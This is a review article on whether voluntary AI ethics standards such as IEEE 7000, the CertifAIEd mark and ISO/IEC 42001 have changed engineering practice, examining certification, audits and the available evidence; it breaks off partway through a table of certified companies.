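# Did voluntary AI ethics standards change engineering practice? A review of the evidence

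## What AI ethics standards are and how their effect can be measured

AI ethics standards are documents that set out how organisations should build, test and manage artificial intelligence responsibly. Committees of experts write them under the rules of a standards body. The best known are the IEEE 7000 series, from the engineers' professional association IEEE, and ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). On their own, these standards are not binding. Companies still adopt them, but it is far from clear that their engineers then build anything differently.

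For a few years before the standards appeared, governments and companies mostly issued principles. *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (2025) recounts that IEEE began work on its first ethics standard in 2016 and that ISO and IEC set up a joint AI committee, SC 42, in 2017. The European Commission announced an AI strategy in 2018, and its expert group issued ethics guidelines in 2019 based on principles such as fairness and the prevention of harm, according to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues, 2025). Principles this general gave engineers no procedure to follow. IEEE approved IEEE 7000 in June 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 that December.

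### How a committee makes a standard

ISO and IEC define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi (2025) adopt this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, and this report uses "consensus standard" in the same sense. Consensus does not require unanimity. ISO/IEC procedural rules require the committee to resolve "substantial objections", but some members may still dislike the result.

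Countries vote on ISO standards through their national standards bodies. Each body can join a committee as a participating member, which votes, or as an observing member, which can only comment. According to ISO, a proposal for a new standard goes to a three-month ballot and passes if a simple majority of participating members approve it and at least five of them nominate experts. The experts draft the text in a working group, formally acting as independent specialists rather than national delegates. The committee then comments on successive drafts until it reaches consensus. After that, every full ISO member may vote, and the draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A final two-month ballot applies the same thresholds. The whole process takes 18 to 36 months, and for AI, Roberts and Ziosi count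 45 participating countries and 25 observers. Because slightly more than a quarter of the votes can block a text, the process favours wording that few members object to, which tends to be general.

IEEE gives votes to people or organisations instead of countries. Under its "individual method", participants act on their own qualifications, while under its "entity method", companies, agencies and universities vote through appointed representatives. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* require all participants to disclose employers and sponsors, and if one party dominates, the default remedy is to merge its votes into one. Three-quarters of the voting members present at IEEE's Standards Board must then approve the text. The number of people involved can be small. Sarah Spiekermann, vice-chair of the group that wrote IEEE 7000, reports in *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Technology and Society,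 2022) that 154 experts took part at some point over five years, 34 of them as working group members. These self-selected experts answered more than a thousand comments, and 77 people, also self-selected, voted in the ballot, 93% of them in favour.

Organisations that manage ISO projects or lend experts bear most of the cost of the work, in salaries and travel. ISO estimates that its Geneva secretariat accounts for only about a fifth. ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* reports income of 49.9 million Swiss francs in 2024: 22.6 million in membership fees, 14.9 million in royalties from members that sell its standards, 7.0 million from its own net sales, and the rest for funded projects such as training. A large software company can afford to lend experts more easily than a consumer group can. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted people whom big technology companies pay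 to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) estimated the imbalance on the committee that writes Europe's AI standards. Of the 143 people it found who claimed to take part, 55% worked for companies or consultancies, 16% for universities and think tanks, and 9% for civil society. These shares are rough, because the committee publishes no list of participants and the group compiled its own from online profiles. The group also campaigns against corporate lobbying, but its figures fit what the interviewees described.

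A finished standard is voluntary almost by definition. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* uses "standard" only for documents with which compliance is not mandatory, and calls the mandatory kind "technical regulations". A standard can become binding when a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature cites it in a statute. A legislature can also reward compliance without requiring it. The EU, for example, presumes that anyone who follows a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request to support an EU law) meets the law's requirements. Most firms will find this incentive impractical to ignore, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

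Ethics standards depend on outside incentives more than most standards do. Railways adopt a common track gauge because trains otherwise couldn't run from one network to another. But a biased hiring tool still works for the company that sells it, and the harm falls on other people. Roberts and Ziosi argue that standards aimed at such harms typically spread only where law, reputation or commerce provides the incentive.

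### Five kinds of document

People use "AI ethics standard" loosely for documents that work in quite different ways.

| Kind | What it covers | Example | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | The duties of an individual professional | The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Conduct, usually after a complaint |
| Process standard | The steps a team follows when it designs a system | IEEE 7000 | Project records |
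| Management system standard | How an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, assesses risk and reviews itself | ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, minutes, internal audits |
| Product performance standard | What the product itself must measure or withstand | Size and strength rules for shipping containers | The product |
| Government framework | Voluntary guidance from a public agency | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, with its functions govern, map, measure and manage | Whatever the organisation chooses to show |

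The row on product performance matters most to whether engineering changed, because it contains so little from AI ethics. An inspector can test a shipping container by loading it until it buckles. Roberts and Ziosi point out that a container standard is detailed enough to build and test against, while AI standards still need more detailed technical specifications, such as particular benchmarks. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European AI committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus more on process than on a specific outcome, and that this makes an outcome harder to enforce. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) describes the design guidance in IEEE 7000 and the NIST framework as rich, but questions whether unenforceable documents can deal with systemic risks at scale.

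### From standard to certificate

ISO and IEC write standards but do not issue certificates. A company that wants one hires a certification body, usually a private auditing firm, which examines the company and issues the certificate under its own name. ISO's *How to become a certification body* recommends that certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for those who audit management systems. An accreditation body, normally the national one, can then confirm that the certification body is competent. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011 (International Accreditation Forum [IAF], 2026). IAF was one of two organisations that ran these evaluations until 1 January 2026, when Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation*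 (2026) supplies a model clause that regulators and purchasers can use to accept only certificates from certification bodies with recognised accreditation.

These checks are somewhat loose. The company picks its own auditor, and ISO advises it to evaluate several, so auditors compete for business from the firms they judge. Accreditation is optional, and ISO cautions that an auditor without it is not necessarily disreputable. Even when the auditor is accredited, the checks mostly concern procedures. The accreditation body looks at how the auditor audits, the auditor looks at whether the company has the management system that the standard requires, and no one in the process has to test the AI model.

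### Five levels of evidence

Suppose a team builds software that ranks job applicants, and a standard requires the team to document a bias test, such as a check on whether the software scores women below equally qualified men. IEEE 7003-2024, a real standard on algorithmic bias, is close to this example. It includes criteria for choosing the data on which a team checks for bias (IEEE, 2024). According to the working group's IEEE page, a "Bias Profile" is central to the method. Evidence that such a standard has had an effect can come at five levels, each harder to reach than the one before.

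1. The standard is available. The team could get hold of the text if it wanted to. IEEE gives this one away as a free PDF. ISO/IEC and the European bodies rely on charging for access, as *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes, so even this level is not automatic.
2. Engineers know it. In a survey, team members can name the standard and say roughly what test it requires. Agreeing that fairness is important doesn't count.
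3. The organisation formally adopts it. Company policy names the standard, a customer's contract demands the bias report, or an auditor issues a certificate. A law that cites the standard belongs here too. All of this exists on paper, and outsiders can often count it.
4. Practice changes. The team runs a test that it would not otherwise have run, picks different data, or holds back a release because of the result. The evidence lies in test logs, version histories and release decisions, set against those of similar teams that had no such standard.
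5. Harm falls. Fewer qualified women lose interviews because of the software. That takes outcomes for real applicants, again with a comparison, since a better score on the team's own test data may not carry over to the people who apply.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, was already offering to help clients create a bias profile in February 2025, which shows that lawyers knew of the standard and saw a market in it, but not what the clients' engineers did. A change in practice, in turn, may not reduce harm. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who build AI in industry, describes practitioners who applied every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding the metrics, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. Such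 a team has changed its practice and would have complete documentation, but its applicants would be no better off. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company "can tick all the boxes" and comply with the law while "the harm may still be there".

Researchers have studied the second level most. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and two ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues find that awareness has clearly grown since 2019 and that reported practice has changed. Before 2022, many practitioners had never tested for fairness or had improvised, while studies after 2023 more often describe established in-house procedures. But this evidence comes mostly from people's accounts of their own work and concerns responsible AI in general, so the change can't be attributed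 to any particular standard. More than 120 of the studies still found that practitioners lacked the expertise or training to do the work well.

### Why counting certificates is not enough

Certificates are the easiest evidence to collect, and they are evidence of the third level. They can fail to reflect the fourth level for two reasons.

One problem in measuring a standard's effect is the selection effect, a difference between adopters and other firms that existed before adoption. Suppose 50 of 100 firms already test for bias. Certification takes little extra work for these 50, so 40 get certified. Of the 50 that don't test, 10 get certified based on their paperwork. If the standard changes no firm's practice, 40 of the 50 certified firms (80%) test for bias, compared with 10 of the 50 uncertified firms (20%). A survey would find a gap of 60 percentage points, none of it caused by the standard.

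Shrishak told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies on AI standards committees offer their internal policies as material for the draft, because the closer the standard is to a company's existing policy, the easier it is for that company to comply. If the final standard matches its policy closely enough, a company can be certified without changing anything.

Following the same firms over time helps, but only partly, because the whole industry is moving. Say that testing rises over two years from 80% to 90% among the firms that certify, and from 20% to 30% among those that don't. Anyone who watched only the certified firms would credit the standard with ten points. The better estimate subtracts one change from the other:

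effect of the standard = (change among adopters) − (change among non-adopters) = 10 − 10 = 0

Even this comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the standard. That assumption fails when a firm seeks a certificate because it has just hired a fairness team. Assigning the standard to teams at random would remove the problem.

The other is symbolic adoption, where an organisation has the certificate or policy but its daily work does not change. Deng and colleagues use the word "decoupling" for a similar gap, which early studies found between corporate AI principles and the routine of technical teams. They report that organisations in fields such as finance, recruitment and healthcare often formally required fairness testing to signal commitment, but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. Symbolic adoption does not require fraud, because an auditor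 can correctly certify that a firm has a bias policy and a person responsible for it even if that person has never delayed a release.

The number of certificates can also understate adoption, because a team may download a free standard and use it seriously without hiring an auditor. Deng and colleagues cite studies of practitioners who have worked the NIST framework into their own procedures, which produces no ISO certificate. The main public database of certificates, CertSearch, covers only accredited ones, as ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* notes, and Roberts and Ziosi found no public dataset on who is adopting which standards. Nor does the number of certificates show whether certified firms changed how they test their models, were already testing them, or still don't test them. Distinguishing these cases requires test records from before and after the audit, which companies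 seldom release.

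## IEEE 7000 and the IEEE ethics mark

IEEE 7000-2021 sets out a process for identifying which human values a planned system will affect and turning them into requirements that engineers can implement. Its effect on engineering should be easier to check than that of most standards, because a team that follows it records where each ethical requirement came from. IEEE also runs CertifAIEd, a certification programme that awards an ethics mark to AI products. Most public information about the standard and the programme comes from people who wrote them, sell them or paid for them.

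### From a courier's complaint to a system requirement

Engineers already had structured methods for getting a system to run, but Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) argued in *Value based Engineering with IEEE 7000* that engineers lacked a repeatable way to identify the values at stake in a particular system and carry them into its technical design. Part of the problem is organisational, because managers decide what goes into a product, engineers decide how to build it, and ethical concerns can get lost in between. According to Agbese and Mohanani (2023), product teams rarely raise ethical requirements with executives unless the law is involved, as with privacy. The group that wrote IEEE 7000 called this gap between managers and engineers the "two-domain problem", as Spiekermann recounts in *Technology and Society*, and wanted a single product roadmap that listed ethical requirements next to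 functional ones. The group also decided against making the standard mainly about AI, so the process applies to any kind of system.

The standard has four main processes and a fifth that accompanies them. A hypothetical company planning an app to assign restaurant orders to bicycle couriers illustrates how they fit together.

The team begins with the context of use. It writes a concept of operations, which describes what the app will do, for whom and in what surroundings, and it lists the people the app will affect, including those who will never order a meal through it, such as couriers and other road users. The team also has to consider other firms' services, such as maps and payments, that will handle the couriers' data. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, count responsibility in these networks of services, which a company can hardly control,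 among the method's main challenges.

Next, the team elicits values with questions from three schools of moral philosophy:

- Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences, so the team asks what benefits and harms would follow if many people used the system.
- Virtue ethics is about character. Here the team asks what the system would do to the character of the people it affects in the long run.
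- Duty ethics is about principles that everyone should follow. The team asks which of its own maxims or priorities the system would touch.

Representatives of the affected groups also answer the questions. If the system is meant for a culture with its own ethical tradition, the standard encourages adding a question from that tradition (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2022). In the example, a courier complains that turning down an order feels risky because the app might offer less work afterwards. The team identifies the value at stake as control over one's working time and ranks it against others, such as fast delivery.

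The team then turns the value into an ethical value requirement, which states what must hold for the product to respect that value. In this example, the requirement might be that a courier can decline an order without losing later work. A programmer can't implement that directly, so in risk-based design the team looks for ways the system could violate the requirement and chooses controls against them. The most likely cause of a violation is the dispatch algorithm, if it favours couriers who accept most of their orders. The team therefore writes a system requirement that the dispatch function must not use a courier's refusals when it ranks couriers for new orders. A tester can check this by running the same batch of orders twice, with and without the refusals in one courier's history, and comparing the offers.

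Transparency management continues throughout this process. The team keeps a value register that links the courier's complaint to the value, the requirement and eventually the feature. After launch, the company checks whether the value has been achieved. Couriers who refuse orders might still lose work, for example, because the algorithm also favours long hours online and these couriers tend to log off early. In that case, the team returns to the requirement and repeats the risk analysis. The register also records why a company "took or failed to take" a value-based decision, in the words of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine.

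A register like this, compared with the company's earlier plans for the app, would come close to proving that practice had changed. But a company could also follow the process and leave the dispatch algorithm unchanged, by ranking fast delivery above the couriers' control of their time and writing down why. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) state in the scope of their later joint edition that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. The result depends heavily on who takes part and how they rank what they hear.

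### The ISO edition and the rest of the series

ISO and IEC adopted the standard as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022, published on 15 November 2022. Danish Standards published Denmark's national edition, *DS/ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022* (2022), ten days later. The new number places the text among the international standards for systems and software engineering, where a requirements engineer might look for it. This makes the standard easier to find and obtain, but availability is the lowest of the five levels of evidence.

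The other standards in the series have narrower subjects. IEEE planned 13 in all, and by August 2021 it had published only IEEE 7010, according to *AI at work* (2021). That paper and *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) give the titles of several more that were then still drafts. The published standards now include:

- IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems
- IEEE 7002, a process for data privacy
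- IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias
- IEEE 7005, on how employers govern data
- IEEE 7007, an ontology (a formal vocabulary) for ethically driven robots and automation
- IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design
- IEEE 7010, on assessing a system's effect on human well-being
- IEEE 7014, on systems that emulate empathy

Outside the series, IEEE 3119 covers the purchase of AI by public bodies.

### What students found with the method

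Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, tested whether the three philosophical questions help people think of ethical requirements. They have an interest in the answer. Spiekermann, vice-chair of the IEEE 7000 group, co-initiated the standard and wrote its first draft in 2017, starting from her own textbook. Bednar worked at the same institute in Vienna.

The participants were 71 master's students in information systems. Twelve worked on a food-delivery app for bicycle couriers, 24 on a smart teddy bear for children aged two to nine, and 35, in 18 teams, on a telemedicine system that refers patients to recommended specialists. The courier app resembled a service already on the market, and the teddy bear was fictitious. The telemedicine system was a real start-up's project, and the start-up's chief executive presented it to the students.

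After about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, the students drew up a product roadmap, a plan of features based on new technology, competitors' products and presumed customer needs. The ethical task came several weeks later, after six hours of teaching on the three ethical theories. The students analysed the same product again, listing benefits and harms, effects on people's character, and personal maxims, and proposed product characteristics in response.

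Coders sorted more than 2,000 ideas into categories, counting each idea only the first time a participant had it. This rule works against the ethical method because the roadmap task always came first, so if a student wrote "privacy" in both tasks, it counted only toward the roadmap.

| Average per student or team | Product roadmap | Ethical analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Potential harms | 0 | 10.02 |
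| Ideas tied to a value | 5.39 | 17.78 |
| Classes of value covered | 2.09 | 4.30 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.33 | 4.94 |
| Originality of value ideas (0 to 1, higher is rarer) | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The number of value ideas rose for every product, from 3.92 to 19.42 for the courier app, from 4.37 to 16.12 for the teddy bear and from 7.72 to 18.89 for telemedicine. Technical values such as IT security and ease of use fell from 61.9% of the value ideas in the roadmaps to 4.7% in the ethical analyses. Students now worried that couriers would feel exhausted and powerless, or that constant play with a digital toy would hold back a child's creativity. The environment still received little attention, with 1.1% of the value ideas.

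The results also partly support the standard's use of several ethical theories. The question about benefits and harms produced the most value ideas, 9.33 on average, compared with 5.94 for character and 2.50 for duty. But students identified 44 of the 47 virtues when analyzing character, so a team that asked only about benefits and harms would probably have missed most of them.

The most striking result, zero harms in the roadmap task against ten in the ethical task, is the least informative. Bednar and Spiekermann told the students to list harms in the ethical task, but to think about technology, competition and customers in the roadmap task. Students who followed these instructions would produce much the same gap even if moral philosophy added nothing to asking whom the product could hurt. The ethical task also came with a second course of lectures and three rounds of questions, and by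 then every student knew the product. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that they did not randomise the order of the tasks, and they urge caution with their significance tests, which found large differences on every measure. A more informative experiment would randomly assign some teams to the IEEE questions and others to a one-page prompt about possible harms, with equal time for both. Researchers showed that random assignment is practical in this field when they tested the ACM's code of ethics.

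The study also covers only the early part of the process. No one shipped anything or had to defend a value against a deadline or a sales target. Bednar and Spiekermann don't expect every value to reach the final roadmap, and they hope companies will run projects to complement the student results. Members of the IEEE working group had already pointed to the likely obstacle, which is that engineers often have neither the time nor the autonomy to work on such requirements.

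### What companies report

Few accounts describe the standard's use in business. *How to Turn Ethical Values Into System Requirements* (Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann, 2025) presents interviews about the standard's origins and early adoption. It appeared in a column in the magazine *IEEE Software* that Pautasso and Zimmermann edit and where practitioners share their experience. The editors coach contributors, and submissions go through anonymous peer review (ZIO, 2020, *Reports of Insights, Stories and Experience Reports*). The editors also suggest questions for contributors, including whether the solution went live and how many users it serves (IEEE Software, *Insights*), but contributors need to answer only some of them. The article's abstract mentions lessons from adoption but no shipped product whose design changed. Interviews like these can explain how adopters understand the standard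 and where they struggle with it, but they are the adopters' own accounts and include no comparison team.

Svenja Schröder, head of requirements engineering at the Austrian IT consultancy msg Plaut, described a more specific example in an interview for IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*. The consultancy and its client, Austria's largest private provider of educational services, are developing an enterprise resource planning system (software for running an organisation's administration) with an AI assistant. The consultancy used IEEE 7000 in a series of workshops that included the client's works council, which represents employees. Schröder reports that the workshops helped to identify risks and blind spots early and gave the client a place to voice worries and wishes.

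This is evidence that engineers held meetings they might not otherwise have held, which is more than a certificate shows. But Schröder names no feature that the team added, dropped or redesigned as a result. The system was also still in development, so there was no shipped design to compare. The account comes from a consultancy that sells such projects and appears on the website of the organisation that publishes the standard. Outsiders would learn more from one altered requirement, shown beside the earlier version, than from the general praise.

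### The CertifAIEd mark

A company earns the IEEE ethics mark through product certification under CertifAIEd, not by following IEEE 7000. IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd* groups the certification criteria under four headings: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The transparency criteria concern the values embedded in a design and the disclosure of choices made in development and operation, according to ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications*.

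A company that wants the mark first collects evidence that its product meets the criteria and presents it in a document called a Case for Ethics. A certifier authorised by IEEE then reviews the document and writes an assessment report, which may suggest improvements. If the certifier is satisfied, the company receives a certificate and the mark, and the product enters a registry, according to IEEE SA. A design change would be easiest to spot from the assessment report, because anyone with both documents could see whether the next release contained a fix the certifier had asked for.

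Vienna was the first city to earn the mark, according to IEEE SA's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021). Wiener Stadtwerke, the city's utilities group, submitted the certified program, which sorts customer emails into categories for the energy supplier Wien Energie. The group took part as a pilot, according to IEEE SA's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City*. A sorting error could delay a reply, but the stakes are far lower than in hiring or medicine.

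The Case for Ethics ran to about 150 pages, according to slides by Wiener Stadtwerke (2022), and the evidence included the system architecture, screenshots, role definitions, minutes of meetings, organisation charts and data analyses. Some criteria concerned the model's tuning and false positives, so the assessment examined the software more closely than an audit of company policies would. The program was in use, and Wiener Stadtwerke tells customers that it is certified. The listed evidence does not include a comparison of the software before and after the assessment. The published accounts, which come from the company and IEEE, show that the product was certified but do not establish that certification changed it.

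The other certified product that can be found belongs to the software company Digicust. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, assessed it over about a year and finished in summer 2024, according to Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust*. The assessment covered both technical and ethical features. Digicust's co-founder Ahmad Haj Mosa welcomed the certificate as a way to strengthen the trust of customers and business partners. A company could gain that commercial benefit even if the assessment had not changed the product.

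Two is a minimum, because IEEE's registry may list products that no one has announced. But IEEE Europe's *IEEE CertifAIEd Product Certification* still offers Vienna, the early case, as its notable example. The programme seems to have reached individuals more readily. Professionals with a year's experience of using AI can take a course and an exam, and further training qualifies them as lead assessors. In a November 2024 press release, IEEE SA reported 167 trained people in 28 countries (Business Wire; also Silicon Canals, *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0*). That figure indicates interest in the subject, and perhaps in the credential, but it doesn't measure how many products those people have examined.

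IEEE has since added a cheaper option for products. A lead assessor can carry out a basic review and submit it to a registry of assessed products (IEEE SA, *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program*). The product is then "assessed", but IEEE states that such a review does not meet the requirements for certification.

| Item | Fee | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to carry out assessments | $999 a year | The lead assessor |
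| Listing of an assessed product | $499 a year | The company |
| Upgrade from assessed to certified | $2,999 once, less the listing fee | The company |

For certification in general, IEEE Europe gives no fixed price or duration and says that both depend on size and scope.

The cheaper option could bring in firms that would never write a 150-page document. It could also make the mark's meaning less clear, since customers may not distinguish an "assessed" logo from a "certified" one. The assessor, who pays for the licence and submits the review on the company's behalf, also has a reason to please the company.

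### Two figures with no traceable source

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a doctoral dissertation in business management at the Lyceum of the Philippines University, gives two statistics that appear to supply the numbers these cases lack. It states that only 18% of Fortune 500 technology firms "fully comply" with IEEE's standards, and that using IEEE P7003, the draft of the bias standard, cut "racial bias false positives" in medical imaging by 31%.

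Du gives no source for the 18% figure in the dissertation, does not define full compliance and does not explain the counting method. Firms have no duty to report whether they follow these voluntary standards, so a real count would need a survey or access to their internal records.

The dissertation cites a 2024 IEEE SA case study, "Technical Report 045", for the 31% figure. But the reference entry has no link, and a web search did not find the report. The dissertation also gives no sample size or baseline, so a reader can't tell how many hospitals' software the figure covers.

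Other numbers in the dissertation have similar problems. Du attributes a 40% reduction in discriminatory loan approvals to pilot studies but doesn't name any. Du also says, without a source, that more than 320 organisations have IEEE AI certifications, which is hard to reconcile with the two certified products identified in public announcements. For the claim that the transparency rules in IEEE P7001 slow systems down by 15% to 22%, Du cites a 2020 paper, although P7001 was still a draft at the time.

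A chatbot also appears to have written some of the text. A passage on IEEE certification ends with "Let me know if you need adjustments to specific sections", and the reference list includes the words "Here are the new references I added". Chatbots can invent plausible statistics and references, so these phrases make the missing report more suspicious. Du's figures may still be correct, but without a source neither the 18% nor the 31% is evidence for or against the standards. That leaves no reliable estimate of how many firms follow the IEEE 7000 series.

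## ISO/IEC 42001: what the certificate shows and how many exist

Adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 should be easier to count than adoption of the IEEE 7000 series, because outside auditors certify organisations against it and ISO has long surveyed certificates for similar standards. What a certificate shows is less clear, because auditors assess a company's AI management system and examine its models mostly through the company's records.

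### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure with ISO 9001, the quality management standard, and ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow a repeating cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains.

- Clause 4 (context): the organisation decides what its management system covers and whose expectations it has to consider.
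- Clause 5 (leadership): top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- Clause 6 (planning): the organisation assesses its AI risks, decides how to treat them and sets objectives.
- Clause 7 (support): it provides the staff, skills and documents that the plan needs.
- Clause 8 (operation): it carries out the plan.
- Clause 9 (performance evaluation): it monitors results, audits itself and reports to management.
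- Clause 10 (improvement): it corrects whatever fell short.

Annex A adds 38 controls, or measures for managing risk, such as a procedure for checking the quality of training data. They come under nine objectives, whose subjects RiskProfs lists as policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessments, system development, data governance, transparency, responsible use and relations with third parties. Another annex names common sources of risk. Its headings in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) include "level of automation" and "technology readiness", which a company still has to translate into something an engineer can check.

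A company chooses which of the 38 controls fit its risks and records its choices, with reasons for leaving out the rest, in a statement of applicability. It also proposes the certificate's scope, meaning the products, teams and activities it will cover. A company with ten AI products can therefore seek certification for only two of them.

The standard requires a risk assessment and, for systems that could seriously affect individuals, groups or society, an impact assessment. For software that ranks job applicants, the risk assessment might record the chance that a biased model leads to a lawsuit, while the impact assessment would describe what happens to applicants whom the model wrongly ranks last.

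The standard sets no limit on acceptable harm for either assessment, so two companies could hold the same kind of model to very different limits and both meet the standard. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risk, notes that the standard has no technical classification of AI failures and no method for scoring a system's exposure to them.

### What an auditor would ask a model developer for

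India's accreditation body, NABCB, examines certification bodies using a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which sets out the audit rules clause by clause. The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the company's documents and judges whether the company is ready. In stage 2, the auditor checks that the management system works in practice and that the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures".

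Suppose a company trains a language model that drafts discharge letters for hospitals. Its release procedure tells engineers to test each new version on 2,000 past cases and to hold back any version that omits a patient's drug allergy in more than two letters. The auditor would probably ask for:

- the AI policy and the name of the person responsible for it
- the statement of applicability, with reasons for each excluded control
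- the risk assessment, and an impact assessment that considers patients
- records of where the training data came from and how the company checked it
- test reports and sign-offs for a sample of released versions
- complaints and incidents, with what the company did about them
- the results of internal audits and management reviews

The auditor would also interview engineers and watch some of the work. If the company had released one version without a test report, the auditor would record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. The company would then have to find the cause and correct it. This is the most plausible way for certification to change engineering, because a team that used to skip the test before a deadline would now have a reason to run it.

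NABCB's checklist does not require the auditor to run the model on new cases, and the standard sets no numerical limit that would make two missed allergies too many. If the company had set its own limit at twenty, a good auditor might question the reasoning, but the company could still pass if its risk assessment supported the figure. The auditor may point out room for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution.

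The company can also declare source code or raw data too sensitive to show. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without them. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access. Some audits may therefore go ahead without the auditor seeing any code.

Auditors work from samples, and the audit report has to include a disclaimer to that effect. Say the company released 20 versions during the year and skipped the allergy test for two of them. If the auditor picks four versions at random, the chance of missing both failures is

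(16/20) × (15/19) ≈ 0.63

so the company would more often than not escape notice. Auditors can do better than chance by asking about the releases that engineers had to rush.

Stage 2 gives some protection against symbolic adoption, since a company that ignores its own policy can fail. The protection is stronger when the policy is specific, because an auditor can catch a breach of "test every version on 2,000 cases" far more easily than a breach of "test appropriately". A company that wants an easy audit can write down what its engineers already do, and the certificate would then confirm existing practice.

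Certificates normally last three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, which need not cover the whole system, and a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. A certificate for the Danish company Auditdata (2026) gives typical dates. The auditor was last on site on 2 April 2026, the certification body made its decision a week later, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027.

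### What ISO/IEC 42006 added for auditors

Certification bodies began auditing AI management systems before any published international standard specified what an AI auditor had to know. They could rely on the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, added requirements specific to AI. ISO (2025) describes these as a way to ensure that certification bodies have the necessary competence and rigour.

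Each auditor now needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing management systems, which can be as little as ten audit days. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, data quality and bias. One year of work with AI is probably enough to follow a test report on a hiring tool, but it seems little preparation for judging whether the developer of a leading model has looked for the right failures.

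Audit team leaders must have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits can count instead. This exception was hard to avoid when few people had audited an AI management system, but it means that some team leaders learned to audit by checking information security risks rather than AI risks.

A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and it may not carry out their internal audits or outsource the certification work. It must ensure that the certification scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, which limits how narrowly a client can define the scope. Every certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that the certificate does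 not authorise product labelling.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic and the data company Snowflake hold some of the best-known certificates. They announced them before ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025, so their first audits could not have followed the published standard, though later surveillance audits could.

Accreditation came later in some countries than in others. BSI (2025), the British standards and certification company, announced in November 2025 that it was the first body the United Kingdom Accreditation Service had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. It also warned of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors, though it has a commercial interest in that warning because it sells accredited audits. Japan's information security accreditor, ISMS-AC, began taking applications the day after ISO/IEC 42006 appeared and accredited its first two bodies in January 2026, according to its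 slide presentation *AIMS適合性評価制度の概要* (Gunji [郡司], 2026).

Gunji also lists accreditations in other countries as of March 2026: 23 from three American accreditors, seven in Turkey, six in South Korea, three in the Netherlands, and two each in India, Singapore and the joint system of Australia and New Zealand. Japan's two bring the total to 47. There are fewer separate certification bodies, because some hold several accreditations. BSI, for example, had three by that month (BSI, 2026). The market is still growing. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* that the Australian and New Zealand accreditor had doubled its number to four by September.

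### Which AI companies hold a certificate, and for what

Several of the largest AI developers and cloud companies now hold certificates. Much of the public record comes from the companies' own announcements. *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* (2026), published by Bright Defense, collects many of them. Bright Defense sells help with certification, so it has a reason to present the standard as something customers expect. The companies below at least partly describe what their certificates cover.

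| Company | Date | Stated coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Announced November 2024 | Four services: Bedrock (access to AI models), Q Business (a workplace assistant), Textract (text extraction) and Transcribe (speech to text) | AWS |
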